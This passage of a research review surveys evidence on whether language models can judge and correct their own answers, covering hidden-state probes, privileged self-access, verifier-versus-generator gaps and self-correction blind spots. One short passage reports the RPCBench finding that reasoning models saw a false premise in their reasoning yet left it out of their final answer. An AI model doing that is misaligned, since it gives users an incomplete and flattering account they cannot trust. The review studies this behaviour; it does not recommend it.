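*Effectiveness of Hidden-State Probes for Localizing Reasoning Failures* (Subhnil, Belkhiter and colleagues, 2026) used a much stronger text baseline, which combined eleven features, such as how often the model wrote about checking or backtracking. On hard mathematics problems, this baseline predicted correctness with an AUC of 0.78 for a 4-billion-parameter model and 0.77 for an 8-billion-parameter model. A probe on the hidden states reached 0.81 for both. The difference was real but smaller than the 0.05 minimum the researchers had set in advance.

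To find out why solutions failed, Subhnil and colleagues then restarted the model from many points in each wrong solution and counted how often it still reached the right answer. Some solutions failed at a single step, after which the model almost never recovered. Others were near misses, where the model could still have succeeded from any point. For the 8-billion-parameter model, the probe did worst on the single-step failures, which are the ones a critic most needs to catch. It rated 81% of them as probably correct, compared with 47% of the near misses.

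They also trained probes to find the failing step. This step usually came late, with a median position 70% to 75% of the way through the solution, so they compared the probes with a rule that always picks a step at a fixed fraction of the solution's length. On the 4-billion-parameter model, a probe trained to find the step did not beat this rule in any of the ten runs. An average of several probes beat it in one of two training set-ups, so the hidden states may contain some information about the step. The labels were also noisy because they came from only 4 to 16 restarts per point.

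A probe's training and design can reverse what it appears to find. Subhnil and colleagues' first probe gave a random single-step failure a higher score than a random near miss 76% of the time. Another probe, with different training labels and a different design, did so only 40% of the time on the same hidden states. This fits Hewitt and Liang's comparison of probes to craftspeople, whose results depend on their skill as well as their materials.

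### What only the model could know

Anyone who reads "the ball costs 10 cents" can redo the sum and find the mistake. But only the model's hidden states might show whether it did the arithmetic or recalled a familiar answer. If a model can use such information to judge its answer, it has knowledge of itself that a reader of the text can't get, which researchers call privileged access.

The usual test gives two models the same evidence about one of them and asks both to predict that model's behaviour. A model with privileged access should predict itself better than the other model can. *Would this change your answer?* (2026) trained Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B to predict how changes to a prompt would affect their own responses and each other's. Each was as good at predicting the other model as that model was at predicting itself. Xiao and colleagues repeated their comparison of correctness predictions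 without training, in case training was hiding an existing advantage, and again found no consistent advantage for self-prediction.

*Privileged Self-Access Matters for Introspection in AI* (2025) asked models about their temperature, a setting that controls how randomly a model picks its next token. Models did no better than chance at telling whether text came from a high or low setting, and no better on their own text than on another model's. The paper argues that a model can seem to introspect when it only knows what high-temperature text usually looks like. Similarly, a model critiquing its own answer can call it doubtful just because such questions are usually hard.

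The clearest sign of privileged access comes from factual recall, where Ashuach and colleagues found a small advantage for a model's own hidden states. The advantage closed about 5% of the gap to a perfect AUC, and in most cases it raised the AUC by only 0.015 to 0.035. Their probes read only the question, before the model answered. The advantage was near zero in the early layers and grew in deeper ones, which fits a signal about whether the model has retrieved a fact. They found no consistent advantage in mathematics at any depth.

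This split makes sense because a critic can check a calculation from its text alone, but can't tell from the text of a factual answer whether the model had stored the fact or made it up. Privileged access may therefore help a model detect when its memory is unreliable, but add little to its ability to verify a proof.

Models' explanations of their own answers give more favourable evidence. *A Positive Case for Faithfulness* reports that these explanations had an advantage over an outside model's, even when the outside model was stronger. Access to private reasoning text may have helped some models, but the Gemma 3 models, which don't write such text, also had an advantage. A model may still explain itself better because its explanation and its answer come from the same habits of reasoning, without examining its hidden states.

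Another way to look for privileged information is to have a second language model describe the first one's hidden states in words. *Do Activation Verbalization Methods Convey Privileged Information?* (Li, Ceballos Arroyo and colleagues, 2026) compared two such methods with a model that saw only the original text. On questions such as which currency a country uses, the text-only Llama 3 model averaged 64% accuracy. The two methods that read Llama 3's hidden states averaged 64% and 38%.

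Li, Ceballos Arroyo and colleagues found that when the describing model had learned facts that the first model hadn't, it often included them in its description as though they came from the first model's hidden states. A describing model that has learned the right answer to the bat-and-ball problem might therefore report that another model had "noticed the error" when that model had only processed the question.

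### Guessing on questions the model can't answer

A model that can tell when it doesn't know something could decline to answer instead of guessing. The benchmarking firm Artificial Analysis measures how often models guess with AA-Omniscience, a test of factual knowledge. The measure is

guessing rate = wrong answers / (wrong answers + questions not answered),

and the firm calls it the "hallucination rate".

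A model can have a low guessing rate without any self-knowledge. Suppose two models would each get 60 of 100 questions right if they answered everything, and neither can tell its right answers from its wrong ones. One always answers, so it gets 40 wrong and declines none, and its guessing rate is 40/40, or 100%. The other answers 10 questions at random and declines 90. It gets about 6 right and 4 wrong, so its guessing rate is 4/94, or about 4%.

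The guessing rate depends both on how well a model's confidence separates right answers from wrong ones and on how much confidence the model requires before answering. The first corresponds to the AUC of the margin in Villuri and colleagues' logic problems, and the second to the threshold. Moving that threshold changed accuracy by 31 points without changing the ranking. Developers can make a model decline more often by rewarding caution, without improving its ability to recognise its own errors. Researchers could compare self-knowledge directly by having every model answer every question and state its confidence, then calculating how often a right answer gets more confidence than a wrong one.

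## When verdicts, written critiques and answers differ in quality

A model can sort its right answers from its wrong ones without being able to explain the errors, and it can solve problems well but judge solutions badly. Some researchers take such mismatches as a sign of imitation. A person who can solve an equation can usually spot a wrong solution to it, so a model that solves equations but misses wrong solutions may only be repeating what critics tend to write. Whether that inference holds depends on how researchers measure the abilities and on what else could cause the mismatch.

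### Three abilities on one scale

In *Self-critiquing models for assisting human evaluators* (2022), Saunders, Yeh and colleagues at OpenAI compared how well the same model generates answers (G), discriminates good answers from bad ones (D), and writes valid critiques (C).

Raw accuracies are a poor way to compare a model's verdicts, critiques and answers. A guess about whether a sum is right succeeds half the time, while a guess at a seven-digit total almost never does, so a model that could not add would seem much better at judging than at answering. Saunders and colleagues instead measured the quality of the final answer a model reaches when it uses each ability.

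- For G, the model writes one answer.
- For D, it writes N answers and keeps the one it rates least likely to contain a flaw.
- For C, it writes N answers and a critique of each. A person decides which critiques are valid and how serious the flaws are, and the answer with the least serious flaw wins.

Suppose N is 2 and each answer independently has a 60% chance of being right. Both answers are right 36% of the time, both are wrong 16% of the time, and exactly one is right 48% of the time. The choice between them matters only when exactly one is right. If choosing by the model's own ratings gives the right answer in three quarters of these mixed pairs, D is 36 + 36 = 72%. If choosing by its critiques gives the right answer in two thirds of them, C is 36 + 32 = 68%. G is 60%, and a perfect judge would reach 84%. D is therefore 12 points higher than G, and C is 4 points lower than D.

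This method compares only answers to the same question, so a model can't raise its score by recognising hard questions. The score also doesn't depend on the model's threshold for approval, because a model that calls both answers flawed can still rate one as worse.

But none of the gaps belongs to just one kind of critic.

| Result | Verification | Human simulator | Surface imitation |
|---|---|---|---|
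| D well above G | Checking is easier than solving | People can tell good answers from bad | Cues such as fluency go along with quality |
| D no better than G | The check is too hard or repeats the original mistake | People find the wrong answers as convincing as the right ones | Right and wrong answers look alike |
| D above C | The model detects a flaw that it can't describe | People sense that an answer is bad but can't say why | The verdict doesn't rest on any particular flaw |

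### OpenAI's measurements

Saunders and colleagues fine-tuned five language models on human demonstrations. Each model learned to answer questions, say whether an answer had flaws, write critiques, and revise answers. They trained each model on all four tasks so that any mistake it could recognise when answering would also be available to it when writing critiques.

The main task was to summarise one aspect of a text. In one example, a story describes a king who does all the work himself, and its last line reveals that he is a character in the video game Minecraft. The model's summary set the story in a medieval kingdom, and the critique was that the summary should mention the video game.

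Labellers who saw eight model critiques of a summary found about 50% more flaws than labellers working alone. To check that the extra flaws weren't false alarms that labellers had accepted, the researchers asked some people to write misleading summaries with a deliberate, hard-to-spot flaw. Assisted labellers found the planted flaw 45% of the time and unassisted ones 27% of the time. The writers of the misleading summaries judged about the same share of each group's critiques valid (71% and 73%).

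A model that simulated a typical labeller would have overlooked most of the planted flaws and so been little help in finding them. But the critiques in the training data came from the same pool of labellers, and different people notice different things. With eight attempts per summary, a model could raise an objection that one careful labeller would have made and another missed. Saunders and colleagues thought their model was unlikely to write a critique that no labeller would have written.

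They also tested four artificial tasks where a program could check whether answers and critiques were right. One was 3-SAT, a logic puzzle in which the solver must set each variable to true or false so that every condition in a list holds.

| Task | What a critique has to name | Better ability |
|---|---|---|
| Summaries | Any flaw, in free text | D |
| 3-SAT | A condition that the solution breaks | D |
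| Adding two six-digit numbers | A wrong digit and its correct value | C |
| Alphabetising words | A missing or extra word, or two neighbours in the wrong order | C |
| Reading questions | A question answered wrongly and its right answer | C |

Verdicts (D) and critiques (C) generally beat answers (G), except on tasks the model couldn't do at all. Larger models wrote more helpful critiques of their own summaries, even though those summaries were harder to fault. But verdicts kept about the same lead over critiques at every model size, and the gap didn't clearly narrow across the tasks as a whole. Saunders and colleagues took this to mean that even large models have relevant knowledge that they don't put into their critiques.

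For summaries, surface imitation could produce the same gap between verdicts and critiques as hidden knowledge. People wrote some of the summaries that the models learned from, and Saunders and colleagues point out that a model might recognise a labeller's writing style and guess that this labeller's work tends to have flaws. Its verdicts would then be better than chance, even though it had not identified a specific flaw to report in a critique.

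### How a critique can beat a verdict

A model could, oddly, name the wrong digit in a sum more reliably than it could tell whether the sum was wrong. This is probably because the measure of critique ability (C) includes an outside check. The model has to write a critique even of a perfect answer, and a person or program then discards the invalid critiques.

Suppose a model's verdicts on whether a sum is right are no better than chance, but its critiques correctly name a wrong digit in half of the wrong sums. Given one right sum and one wrong one, its verdicts pick the right sum 50% of the time. If a checker tests the model's critiques instead, it rejects any critique of the right sum, because no digit in it is wrong, and confirms the critique of the wrong sum half the time. The right sum is chosen whenever the checker confirms that critique, and half the time when it doesn't, because the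 choice is then random. This raises accuracy to 75%, a gain of 25 points with no improvement in the model's own verdicts.

The reading task makes this especially easy because, with two questions and four options each, only six critiques are possible, and a model that guesses among them will often be right. Saunders and colleagues found that the models' critiques on this task were close to perfect, and that deciding when to object was harder.

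They suspected that C beat D in all three cases because of the checker's help. Replacing the checker with the model's own estimate of whether a critique is valid would test this. They expected D to come out ahead in that test, but didn't run it on these tasks. Another possible explanation is that writing a critique gives the model room to work, so it might find an error it would have missed in an instant verdict.

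On 3-SAT, the models were better at telling that a solution failed than at naming a condition it broke. This result is harder to explain away because the critiques have a fixed form, so the model needs no special vocabulary, and the checker's help should have favoured C. The models may have relied on some statistical cue, or they may have tested many conditions at once and kept only the overall result.

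### Answering well and judging badly

Several well-known results from 2023 and 2024 suggested that models are better at producing answers than at judging them. The measurements are now mainly of historical interest because they cover GPT-4 and its contemporaries, but people still use the arguments built on them.

In *The Generative AI Paradox*, West, Lu and colleagues (2023) proposed that models trained to reproduce expert work learn to produce it without needing to understand it. They predicted that if a person and a model generate equally good answers, the person will be clearly better at understanding such answers. On 10 of 13 language datasets, at least one of GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 did better than people at writing answers but worse at picking the right answer from a list. GPT-4 picked the right summary of a news article 100% of the time when the wrong options were obviously off topic, but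 only 19% of the time when they were subtly wrong, while people stayed consistently accurate. GPT-4 also wrote a story about friends who spent years sketching designs for a house, and then answered that the story mentioned only one design.

Surface imitation predicts the fall from 100% to 19%, since the harder options remove the easy cues. But the paradox doesn't imply that a model's D is below its own G. A model could judge better than it writes and still judge worse than a person who writes equally well. The two scores also came from different tests. For generation, raters decided whether a written answer was acceptable. In a separate comparison, they often preferred GPT-4's answers to human ones for their length and elegance. If those qualities also made raters more likely to accept an answer, the test overstated how well the models generate.

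Stechly, Valmeekam and Kambhampati (2024), in *On the Self-Verification Limitations of Large Language Models*, avoided human ratings by using problems that a program can check. GPT-4 had to combine four numbers to make 24, colour the points of a network so that no two linked points shared a colour, or plan how to rearrange a stack of blocks. A fourth task, Mystery Blocksworld, used the same logic as the block problems but gave the actions unfamiliar names. GPT-4 proposed a solution, criticised it and tried again, for up to 15 rounds. In other versions, a program that never made mistakes judged the solutions instead.

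| Task | One attempt | GPT-4 judges itself | Program says only "wrong" | Program names the first error | Program picks from 15 fresh attempts |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Make 24 | 5% | 3% | 36% | 38% | 28% |
| Graph colouring | 16% | 2% | 38% | 37% | 40% |
| Blocksworld | 40% | 55% | 60% | 87% | 68% |
| Mystery Blocksworld | 4% | 0% | 10% | 8% | 9% |

Self-critique made GPT-4 worse on three of the four tasks, mostly because it rejected correct solutions. In a separate test of its verdicts, it approved 5 of 118 correct colourings and 25 of 382 wrong ones. Its accuracy was 72.4%, lower than the 76.4% it would have scored by rejecting every colouring.

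Stechly and colleagues concluded that the content of a critique hardly matters, and that most of the gain comes from many guesses and a reliable judge. This fits three of the tasks. But in Blocksworld, naming the first error raised GPT-4's success from 60% to 87%, compared with 68% from fresh attempts, so GPT-4 could use a correct critique, at least on this task.

The two block tasks are the most useful for separating verification from imitation, because checking a plan takes the same steps in both. GPT-4 rejected 15% of valid plans when the actions had familiar names and 97% when they didn't. A check that followed only the stated rules wouldn't depend on the names. GPT-4 may have judged familiar plans partly by whether they sounded sensible, or the unfamiliar names may have made it worse at tracking the rules.

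In written critiques of expressions that all equalled 24, GPT-4 calculated 24 for 81.6% of them but approved only 79.1%. So it rejected at least 2.5% of the expressions after calculating their value correctly, and those verdicts weren't verification.

### Finding an error and fixing it

Tyen, Mansoor and colleagues (2023), in *LLMs cannot find reasoning errors, but can correct them*, split self-correction into finding a mistake and correcting it. They collected 2,186 step-by-step solutions from PaLM 2, a Google model, to tasks such as sorting words or tracking shuffled objects. In one solution, PaLM 2 dropped the word "hypochlorite" while sorting four words. People without special training marked the first mistake in most of the solutions and agreed almost perfectly. GPT-4, the best model, correctly located the mistake or reported that there was none only 52.9% of the time.

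Tyen and colleagues then told PaLM 2 where its mistakes were. It went back to the faulty step, wrote a different one and continued from there. This corrected 18% to 44% of the wrong answers, depending on the task. Going back to a random step corrected 5% to 22%, so giving it the location helped a good deal.

But PaLM 2 didn't have to identify what was wrong with a step to fix it. The procedure drew new versions of the step, up to eight, until one differed from the original. This mostly tests generation with a hint, and the result shows that PaLM 2 could often produce a better step.

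The low scores for finding mistakes also depended heavily on the prompt. On logical deduction problems, GPT-4 located 67.7% of mistakes when it answered yes or no for each step, but only 10.3% when it reasoned about each step first. On problems about tracking shuffled objects, reasoning first raised its score from 65.3% to 90.7%.

One explanation for such failures is that the model doesn't know the right answer. *LLMs cannot spot math errors* (2025) tested this by giving models the reference solution along with a student's wrong one, and reports that they still struggled to locate the error. Not knowing the answer can't explain that result, but the models may have had trouble following a student who set up the problem differently from the reference solution.

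### Judging better than answering

A model that verifies answers should often judge answers better than it produces them, because many problems are easier to check than to solve. *Why is Your Language Model a Poor Implicit Reward Model?* (2025) tested this with routes through a network that visit every point once and return to the start. Finding such a route can take a very long search, but checking one only requires following it. Language models trained to score proposed routes learned to verify them accurately but couldn't generate them. The paper also proves that learning to verify in this way doesn't require learning to generate.

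There is no such shortcut for facts, since a model either has information about the capital of France or doesn't. But models can recognise facts that they can't recall. In *The Future of Facts*, Davidson, Surina and Gulcehre (2026) trained eight models on sentences about invented facts, such as the cure for a made-up disease. The models could confirm a fact before they could state it. During later training on unrelated material, they lost the ability to state the fact before they lost the ability to confirm it.

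Davidson and colleagues then changed the cure and trained the models on sentences stating the new one. When asked for the cure, the models named the new one, but they accepted both the new and the old as correct. No training sentence had said that the old cure was wrong. The models seem to have accepted statements based on whether they had seen them before, which works well until the facts change. GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3 models showed a weaker version of this. Asked whether a song held a certain place in the Billboard chart in a given week, they wrongly accepted songs that had held that place a week earlier or later more often than random songs from the top ten.

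GPT-5.4 also judged old basketball results better than it recalled them. For games from around 2013, it gave the right score 50% of the time, accepted the right score 80% of the time and rejected a wrong one 88% of the time. Its verdicts therefore averaged 84%, 34 points above its recall. Part of that gap arises because guessing would get 50% of the verdicts right but almost none of the scores. If we rescale the verdicts so that guessing counts as 0 and perfection as 100, they come to 68, and the gap shrinks to 18 points.

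The same caution applies to a more dramatic result in *Benchmarking at the Edge of Comprehension* (2026). GPT-3.5 Turbo, by then a very old model, answered 15.7% of questions correctly, while 95.3% of its verdicts in critiques of answers matched those of the much stronger GPT-5.4. All eight models compared had agreement rates between 88% and 96%. But a critic could also score that high by giving the same verdict every time, if that verdict is nearly always right. The measure also counts agreement as a success when both models are wrong because they share a misconception.

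### Judging one's own mistakes

Lu, Teehan and colleagues (2025), in *When Does Verification Pay Off?*, measured how much a judge improves on the answers it receives. In their test, a model keeps producing solutions until a judge accepts one. In the long run the share of accepted solutions that are right equals the judge's precision, so

gain = precision − solver's accuracy.

If a solver gets 60 of 100 problems right, and the judge accepts 54 of the right solutions and 10 of the wrong ones, the judge's precision is 54/64, or 84%, which is 24 points higher than the solver's accuracy.

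Across 37 models and nine sets of problems, models gained least from judging their own solutions and most from the judgement of a different model family. The more similar two models' solutions were, the more often one accepted the other's wrong answers, which suggests that similar models share misconceptions. A model that calculates 7 × 8 as 54 while solving a problem is likely to get 54 again when it checks, and will then approve its own mistake. A model can therefore judge its own solutions poorly even if it really does check them. Newer reasoning models may gain little from judging their own solutions because they already check while solving, which leaves mostly the errors that their checks can't catch.

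Lu and colleagues found larger gains for mathematics and logic than for factual questions, where verifying an answer takes much the same knowledge as producing it. This only appears to conflict with the finding that models recognise facts before they can recall them, because the two studies used different kinds of wrong answers. Davidson and colleagues supplied the wrong candidates themselves, while Lu and colleagues used mistakes that models had made. A model's own wrong answer is usually plausible to it, so it is harder for the model to reject than one that somebody else made up.

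*Blind Spots* (2026) separated judging from answering by having every judge choose from the same attempts. The tasks involved typing commands into a computer, and a small model, Qwen3.5-9B, made 32 attempts at each. A judge's possible gain is limited by how many tasks have a successful attempt. For example, if a random attempt succeeds on 20% of tasks and at least one attempt succeeds on 60%, a judge can gain at most 40 percentage points. On the harder set of tasks, the large model GLM-5.2 achieved 65% of the possible gain, and the small models achieved 41% to 45%. The small models could produce successful attempts but were much worse at recognising them. The difference can't come from some judges having harder attempts to judge, since they all saw the same ones.

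### Grading proofs in 2026

The evidence on newer models is best for mathematical proofs, where skill at answering has risen fastest. In *Do We Need Frontier Models to Verify Mathematical Proofs?*, Naik, Shabadi and colleagues (2026) tested six models on olympiad proofs that experts had graded. They averaged each model's accuracy on sound proofs with its accuracy on flawed ones, so a model that approved everything would score 50%. Qwen3.5-35B scored 76.6% and Gemini 3.1 Pro 87.7%. These scores show real ability, far beyond GPT-4's on graph colouring, but even the best of these models made many mistakes.

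Naik and colleagues noticed that models approved flawed proofs in two ways. Sometimes a model repeated the faulty argument and agreed with it, and sometimes it supplied a missing step itself and then passed the proof as complete. In the second case, the model had done the mathematics, perhaps better than the proof's author, but hadn't treated the omission as a flaw.

To test whether the smaller models lacked the ability to detect errors, Naik and colleagues searched for better prompts. One prompt made use of the second weakness by telling the model to repair the proof, then reject it if the repair was substantial. GPT-OSS-120B correctly identified all but 3 of 140 errors under at least one of 12 prompts (all but 5, according to the paper's introduction). With the strictest prompt alone, it found 108.

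This result came from the same 140 proofs that guided the search, and another model had written the reference descriptions of the errors. Prompts designed to find errors also rejected up to 37% of sound proofs. A second search produced a more balanced set of prompts, which accepted a proof only if at least 8 of 12 judgements were favourable. This set raised Qwen3.5-35B from 75.5% to 85.2% on one dataset. A good part of the gap between small and large models therefore came from how they were prompted.

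Ospanov, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *Can LLMs Reliably Grade Olympiad Proofs?*, planted errors in correct proofs from a 2025 American olympiad, so they knew what was wrong and how many of the seven points to deduct. Two experts graded the resulting 48 solutions. Their agreement was 0.76 on a scale where 0 is chance, 1 is perfect, and larger disagreements count for more. None of 20 models agreed with the experts that well. However, partial credit is partly a matter of convention. The experts gave the same score only 58% of the time, and a model could find every planted error but take off the wrong number of points.

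The results also depend on the material. *Beyond Benchmarks* (2026), from the evaluation project MathArena, found automated grading accurate on real model-written competition proofs, although two of the graders, Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview, made serious mistakes and marked some models more generously than people did. When MathArena asked models to prove false statements, most of them produced a "proof" in the large majority of cases. Only GPT-5.5 did well, scoring 72%. A request for a proof presupposes that the statement is true, and most of the models accepted that. They failed to start a check, which is little evidence of how well they check when someone asks them to.

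Difficulty still affects how well current models judge answers. In *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (2026), one model questioned another's answers to 513 very hard multiple-choice questions. A Claude Haiku model let 32.1% of a Claude Sonnet model's false answers stand, and 25.0% of its true ones, a difference that could be due to chance. In a pairing of GPT and Gemini models, 73.5% of true answers and 36.9% of false ones stood. The paper suggests that the weaker judge may have lacked the knowledge to check difficult claims and so challenged only those it partly understood.

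### What a gap can and can't prove

Each of these mismatches has at least one explanation other than imitation, and a suitable design can exclude it.

| Explanation | How it produces a gap | Design that excludes it |
|---|---|---|
| The check is too hard | The model can't follow the answer it is judging | Plant errors in steps that the model gets right by itself |
| Misplaced threshold | The model approves or rejects nearly everything | Make it choose between answers to the same question |
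| Shared misconception | The check repeats the mistake in the answer | Use errors that the model wouldn't make |
| Missing vocabulary | The model detects a flaw but can't describe it | Give critiques a fixed form, such as naming a digit |
| Unsuitable prompt | The model can check but doesn't | Try many prompts, on sound answers as well as flawed ones |

No study covers the whole table. Saunders and colleagues avoided the threshold problem by having models choose between two answers, but the models were judging their own work, so shared misconceptions could still lower D. Stechly and colleagues had a program that could determine the correct verdict, but GPT-4's yes-or-no verdicts didn't show how much of its trouble came from a readiness to reject. *The Validation Gap* comes closer, because it used simple sums that the models could do and paired each flawed solution, which the models hadn't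 written, with a sound one. It also traced the failure to its cause inside the models, which is much better evidence than a gap in the scores.

When a model that reasons in writing doesn't mention a flaw in a request, the easiest explanation to test is that it lacked the words to describe the flaw. *RPCBench* (2026) gave seven of these models requests for recommendations that rested on a false premise. In 26.9% of the cases where a model's reasoning identified the false premise, its final answer didn't mention it. The model had already described the flaw in its reasoning, so the omission must have another cause, such as a habit of giving people what they ask for.

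Training can also close a gap without showing what caused it. In *Critic-CoT*, Zheng, Lou and colleagues (2025) trained a model to criticise solutions step by step, and its own answers improved too, as they did for the models that learned to judge mathematics. This suggests that criticising and answering rely on some of the same mechanisms, but more practice at mathematics would improve both even if they didn't.

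The absence of a gap is even weaker evidence. People supplied the ground truth for the summaries, so a model that predicted their judgements perfectly would have received the highest possible D, and one that wrote whatever convinced them would have received the highest possible C. The scores therefore could not have distinguished a perfect simulator of human judges from a perfect verifier.

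## Whether models notice and correct their own errors while reasoning

In most of the experiments so far, someone showed a model an answer and asked the model to judge it, so the request prompted the check. When a model works through a problem alone, it has to start the check itself and then carry it out correctly.

Early work on self-correction, such as Huang and colleagues (2024), also studied models that reviewed an answer after a user asked them to. *From Decorative to Load-Bearing* (Jia and Mu, 2026) summarizes the result as showing that such reviews don't work reliably without outside feedback. Later reasoning models often write "wait" or "let me check" in the middle of a solution without being asked.

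### The same error in two places

In *Self-Correction Bench*, Tsui (2025) tested whether models correct an error less often when it appears in their own text. One test question is "What is the answer of 1 + 1?", with the wrong answer "The answer is 3." In one version, the wrong answer is part of the user's message. In the other, Tsui puts the same words at the start of the model's response and lets the model continue. In this example, the model corrects the user at some length, but when the error is in its own response, the model stops without correcting it.

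If a model corrects an error in the user's message, it has the knowledge to correct the same error in its own text. Tsui therefore measures

blind spot = 1 − (accuracy with the error in the model's own text) / (accuracy with the error in the user's message),

where accuracy is how often the model goes on to reach the right answer. On school mathematics problems, Claude Sonnet 4 reached the right answer 97.4% of the time when the error was in the user's message and 65.5% of the time when it was in its own text. Its blind spot was 1 − 0.655/0.974, or 32.8%. On trivial questions like 1 + 1, the two accuracies were 99.7% and 42.7%, so the blind spot was larger even though the errors were easier to spot.

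Tsui used three sets of problems to test 14 open models that had no reasoning training, and their blind spot averaged 64.5%. Tsui planted the errors, so this figure doesn't measure how often models overlook their own mistakes in ordinary use. Tsui also collected mistakes that three small models had made themselves and left uncorrected. When Tsui moved these mistakes into the user's message, the models corrected only 4.3% to 10.8% of them, depending on the model and the source of the problems. The problems may have been too hard, or the models may have repeated the original misconception when checking.

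Moving the error between a user's message and the model's response also changes the context in which the model continues. After a user's message, the model begins a new reply, and a user who writes "The answer is 3" seems to be inviting a reaction. If the error is in its own response, the model is continuing a text that already looks finished. Tsui acknowledges that the design can't separate the effects of these differences, so the blind spot may have little to do with how models process their own work.

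### Adding "Wait"

Adding the word "Wait" after the error reduced the blind spot by 89.3% on average, without any training. Other words that often introduce a correction also helped. The table gives the average accuracy of the models without reasoning training.

| Position of the error and added word | Trivial questions | School mathematics | Solutions with real model errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Own text, nothing added | 49.9% | 18.3% | 20.0% |
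| Own text, "However" | 89.7% | 60.2% | 43.8% |
| Own text, "But" | 92.2% | 61.1% | 43.0% |
| Own text, "Wait" | 95.7% | 79.6% | 50.4% |
| User's message, nothing added | 91.0% | 88.1% | 62.0% |

A model could respond to "Wait" by imitation alone, since people who write "wait" usually go on to take something back. Half of the trivial questions offer only two options, such as which of two numbers is smaller, so a model that takes back its wrong answer is left with the right one. On school mathematics, the model also has to produce the right number, which "Wait" doesn't supply. The rise from 18.3% to 79.6% is therefore good evidence that the models reworked the problems. But every solution in the benchmark contains an error, so the results don't show how often "Wait" would make a model abandon a right answer.

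### Why models seldom correct themselves unprompted

People usually correct their mistakes before anyone else reads the text, so a finished solution rarely contains a wrong step followed by a correction. A model trained on such solutions learns to carry on after a wrong step as if it were right. On this reading, the blind spot comes from imitating finished human text.

Tsui counted words that often mark a correction, such as "wait", "hold on" and "but", in datasets that developers use for fine-tuning. In the ordinary datasets, the median example contained none, and 95% of examples contained at most one or two. In two large datasets written by reasoning models, the medians were 30 and 170. The counts include "but" and "however" in simple contrasts, so real corrections are even rarer in the ordinary datasets than these words are.

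To test whether training data cause the blind spot, Tsui fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B on 5,306 examples of written reasoning that included corrections. The blind spot shrank by 76.0%. On school mathematics, the model's accuracy after errors in its own text rose from 1.9% to 36.3%. Its accuracy after errors in the user's message fell from 65.2% to 55.6%, which accounts for a small part of the improvement in the ratio between the two accuracies. Over 98% of the examples weren't about mathematics, so they probably taught the model when to reconsider rather than how to calculate.

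Some models can answer with or without written reasoning, which allows a comparison within one model. Averaged over the three sets of problems, Qwen3-14B recovered from 11.7% of the errors in its own text without reasoning and 84.3% with it. Without reasoning but with "Wait" added, it recovered from 86.8%. The model could evidently correct most of these errors without reasoning, but it rarely began to do so unless "Wait" was added.

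Tsui also found an internal difference between errors in the user's message and errors in the model's own text. The difference between the average hidden states for the two gives a direction that represents whose turn the text belongs to. When Tsui pushed Llama-3.1-8B's hidden states towards the "user's message" end of this direction while the model processed errors in its own text, its accuracy on school mathematics rose from 1.9% to 25.8%. An equally strong push in a random direction had no effect. "Wait" barely moved the hidden states along this direction, so it must start corrections in some other way.

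The idea that models merely imitate human critics explains well why they fail to start a check, but it explains much less of what happens once they start one. After writing "Wait", a model has to reach a right answer that appears nowhere in the prompt. That requires working on the problem, even if the model learned to write "Wait" by copying others.

### A spectral account of the blind spot

Petrova and Vejsiu (2026), in *Spectral Origins of the Self-Correction Blind Spot in Autoregressive Generation*, explain the blind spot by the way errors grow inside a model. Suppose an error slightly disturbs the model's hidden state. At each later step t, a matrix J describes how a small change in the previous hidden state alters the next one. Multiplying these matrices gives

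F = J₁J₂ … J_T,

which turns the first disturbance into its effect T steps later. The spectral radius ρ is the size of F's largest eigenvalue. If ρ is below 1, repeated application of F makes every disturbance fade. Petrova and Vejsiu argue that the blind spot occurs exactly when ρ is at least 1, because the error then persists and shifts the model's own expectations, so the model can no longer recognise it as an error. They report a ρ of 1.31 for Llama-3-8B and 0.74 for QwQ-32B, a reasoning model.

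This account and Tsui's make different predictions.

| Case | If training data cause the blind spot | If error growth causes it |
|---|---|---|
| Supervised fine-tuning on examples of correction | The blind spot shrinks | The blind spot remains until reinforcement learning lowers ρ |
| "Wait", in a model with a ρ of at least 1 | It can start a correction | It can't work until reinforcement learning lowers ρ |
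| Planted errors that the model didn't generate | The blind spot appears, because the text looks like the model's own | No blind spot, because it arises from errors the model generates |

Tsui's results favour the training-data account in all three cases. The first conflict is the least clear, because Petrova and Vejsiu conclude that reinforcement learning is necessary, but their theorem covers only fine-tuning on error-free examples. The third is more serious, because Tsui planted the errors in both positions and the blind spot still appeared, even though the model had generated neither error.

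The mathematics also has problems. Petrova and Vejsiu say that a word such as "Wait" starts a correction if its relative effect on the hidden state exceeds (1 − ρ)/(1 + ρ), but their proof derives the opposite inequality. To match Tsui's result for "Wait", they use a ρ of 0.95, but their first theorem implies that there is no blind spot at that value. They report an average blind spot of 64.5% before any correction, but the rates they list for the four language models average about 36%. Their account is therefore weak evidence against the simpler explanation based on training data.

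### What happens after "let me check"

Reasoning models have learned to start checking their answers, but these checks may not verify anything. Kang, Deng and colleagues (2025) examined this in *First Try Matters*, using eight reasoning models with 7 to 685 billion parameters. They collected 3,427 solutions to competition and school mathematics problems from each model, and used another language model to find every point where a solution stated an answer. They call the text between one answer and the next a reflection.

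Over 90% of the reflections ended with the same answer as before or with another right answer, and in most cases under 2% turned a wrong answer into a right one. The text after the first answer took up 16.8% to 47.8% of a model's tokens but raised its accuracy by only 1.4 to 3.5 percentage points. Models also reflected more on easy problems than on hard ones, the opposite of what we would expect if they checked when in doubt.

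The counts depend on what qualifies as a reflection. *Self-Verification Dilemma* (2026) includes only steps that explicitly refer to the model's own reasoning, so redoing a sum without comment wouldn't count. Kang and colleagues include everything written between two answers, but leave out any check before the first answer. Such early checks can be useful. *ReasoningFlow* (2026) found that when models checked and corrected individual steps, the share of correct steps rose from 64% to 84%. In one example, a model gives the weight of a chemical group as 16 + 13 = 31, questions it, and recalculates 16 + 29 = 45. If a model makes a correction like this before its first answer, the check may be why that answer is right.

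### How often a sound check should correct

We should expect corrections to be rare if most first answers are right. Suppose a model attempts 100 problems, gets 95 right at first, and reflects on each answer six times. A perfect check would correct the five wrong answers at the first reflection and confirm every answer afterwards, so 5 of the 600 reflections, or 0.8%, would be corrections. A check that always confirms the answer would make no corrections, so the two correction rates would differ by less than one percentage point.

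A better measure is the share of wrong first answers that the model later corrects. We can calculate this share for DeepSeek-R1-0528, the largest model Kang and colleagues studied, from the accuracy they report for first and final answers. The results below are net of any right first answers that the model changed to wrong ones.

| Measure | MATH-500 (easier) | AIME 2025 (harder) |
|---|---|---|
| First answers that are right | 95.2% | 85.8% |
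| Final answers that are right | 98.4% | 86.2% |
| Reflections per solution | 5.3 | 2.0 |
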